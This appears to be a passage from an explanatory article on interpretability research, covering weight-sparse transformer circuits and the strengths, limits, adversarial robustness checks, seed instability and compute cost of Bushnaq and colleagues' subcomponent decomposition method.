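In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained their own transformers rather than decomposing ordinary ones. They required most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then pruned the models to find small circuits for simple tasks. These circuits are much easier to read than those in ordinary models because they have few connections and many of their neurons correspond to recognizable concepts.

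Jacob Drori later found that these small circuits can be unfaithful, meaning that they do the task differently from the full model. The six subcomponents have the same problem. Pruning that rewards a circuit only for doing the task may select parts that do it in a new way once the rest of the model is gone. Sparse weights make a circuit easier to understand, but we still need a separate test of whether the full model uses it. We could remove a part from both the circuit and the full model, as in the bracket example, and compare the effects.

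### How strong the adversary should be

An adversary can also be too strong. Suppose the 200 small contributions in the earlier example are noise from circuits the model isn't using for the current input. Normally they nearly cancel, and most people would say the model doesn't need those circuits. But an adversary that can remove each contribution separately could remove all the negative ones and change the logit by 10. An unrestricted adversary would therefore reject decompositions that are correct for practical purposes. The interference weights in the previous section suggest that real language models contain a lot of this noise.

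Bushnaq and colleagues respond by restricting the adversary. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, wants its behaviour on other subjects to stay the same. They are very unlikely to choose a set of subcomponents that happens to amplify the noise in one unrelated text, and if they did, the edit would fail only on that text. In evaluations, the adversary must therefore use the same r values for a whole batch of texts, so it gains most from faults that affect many of them.

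This is a reasonable response to the problem of random noise, but it doesn't explain why an adversary that took 160 or more steps ruined the predictions, because that adversary already had to use the same r values for 128 passages. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but say they don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much is necessary. The answer affects how many subcomponents count as needed. For the princess prompt, the number rose from 6 to 150 when the search included an adversary, and a stronger adversary might raise it further.

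The adversary may also be too strict because it can change each subcomponent separately, even if several of them form one component that nobody would want to split. Grouping subcomponents during training instead of afterwards would avoid this, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether it makes much difference in practice.

### Different runs find different subcomponents

The method finds different subcomponents when it is run with different random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with five seeds and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, where identical subcomponents would score 1 and untrained ones scored 0.01. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. The backup example shows how this could happen, because the definition allows either of two parts to be the important one. A claim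 that the model needs a particular subcomponent therefore applies only to the decomposition it came from.

The number of subcomponents in use was more stable. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues provided between half and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run. This count used a different criterion from the one that gave 10,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features when more were available, and often split one feature into several narrower ones.

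Bushnaq and colleagues tested their interpretation of one subcomponent by editing the model. The subcomponent responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and they replaced its output vector U with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, which supports their interpretation. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, and they acknowledge that they picked the example because it looked easy.

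### Cost and scale

The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the amount used to train the original model. But each training step took a lot of compute, because it also involved the adversary and the network that predicts importances. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, that network has about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to explain. Its predictions can be wrong, so an importance of 0 is an estimate, which one can check by removing the subcomponent.

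Larger models will probably need a larger importance network, and deeper ones may need more adversarial steps. Applying the method to a new model also takes trial and error, especially in setting the two learning rates and the penalty on importance. If the penalty is too weak, too many subcomponents count as important at once, and if it is too strong, the decomposition no longer reproduces the model's output. Decomposing a model only for a particular kind of text could reduce the work, but the result would apply only to that kind of text.
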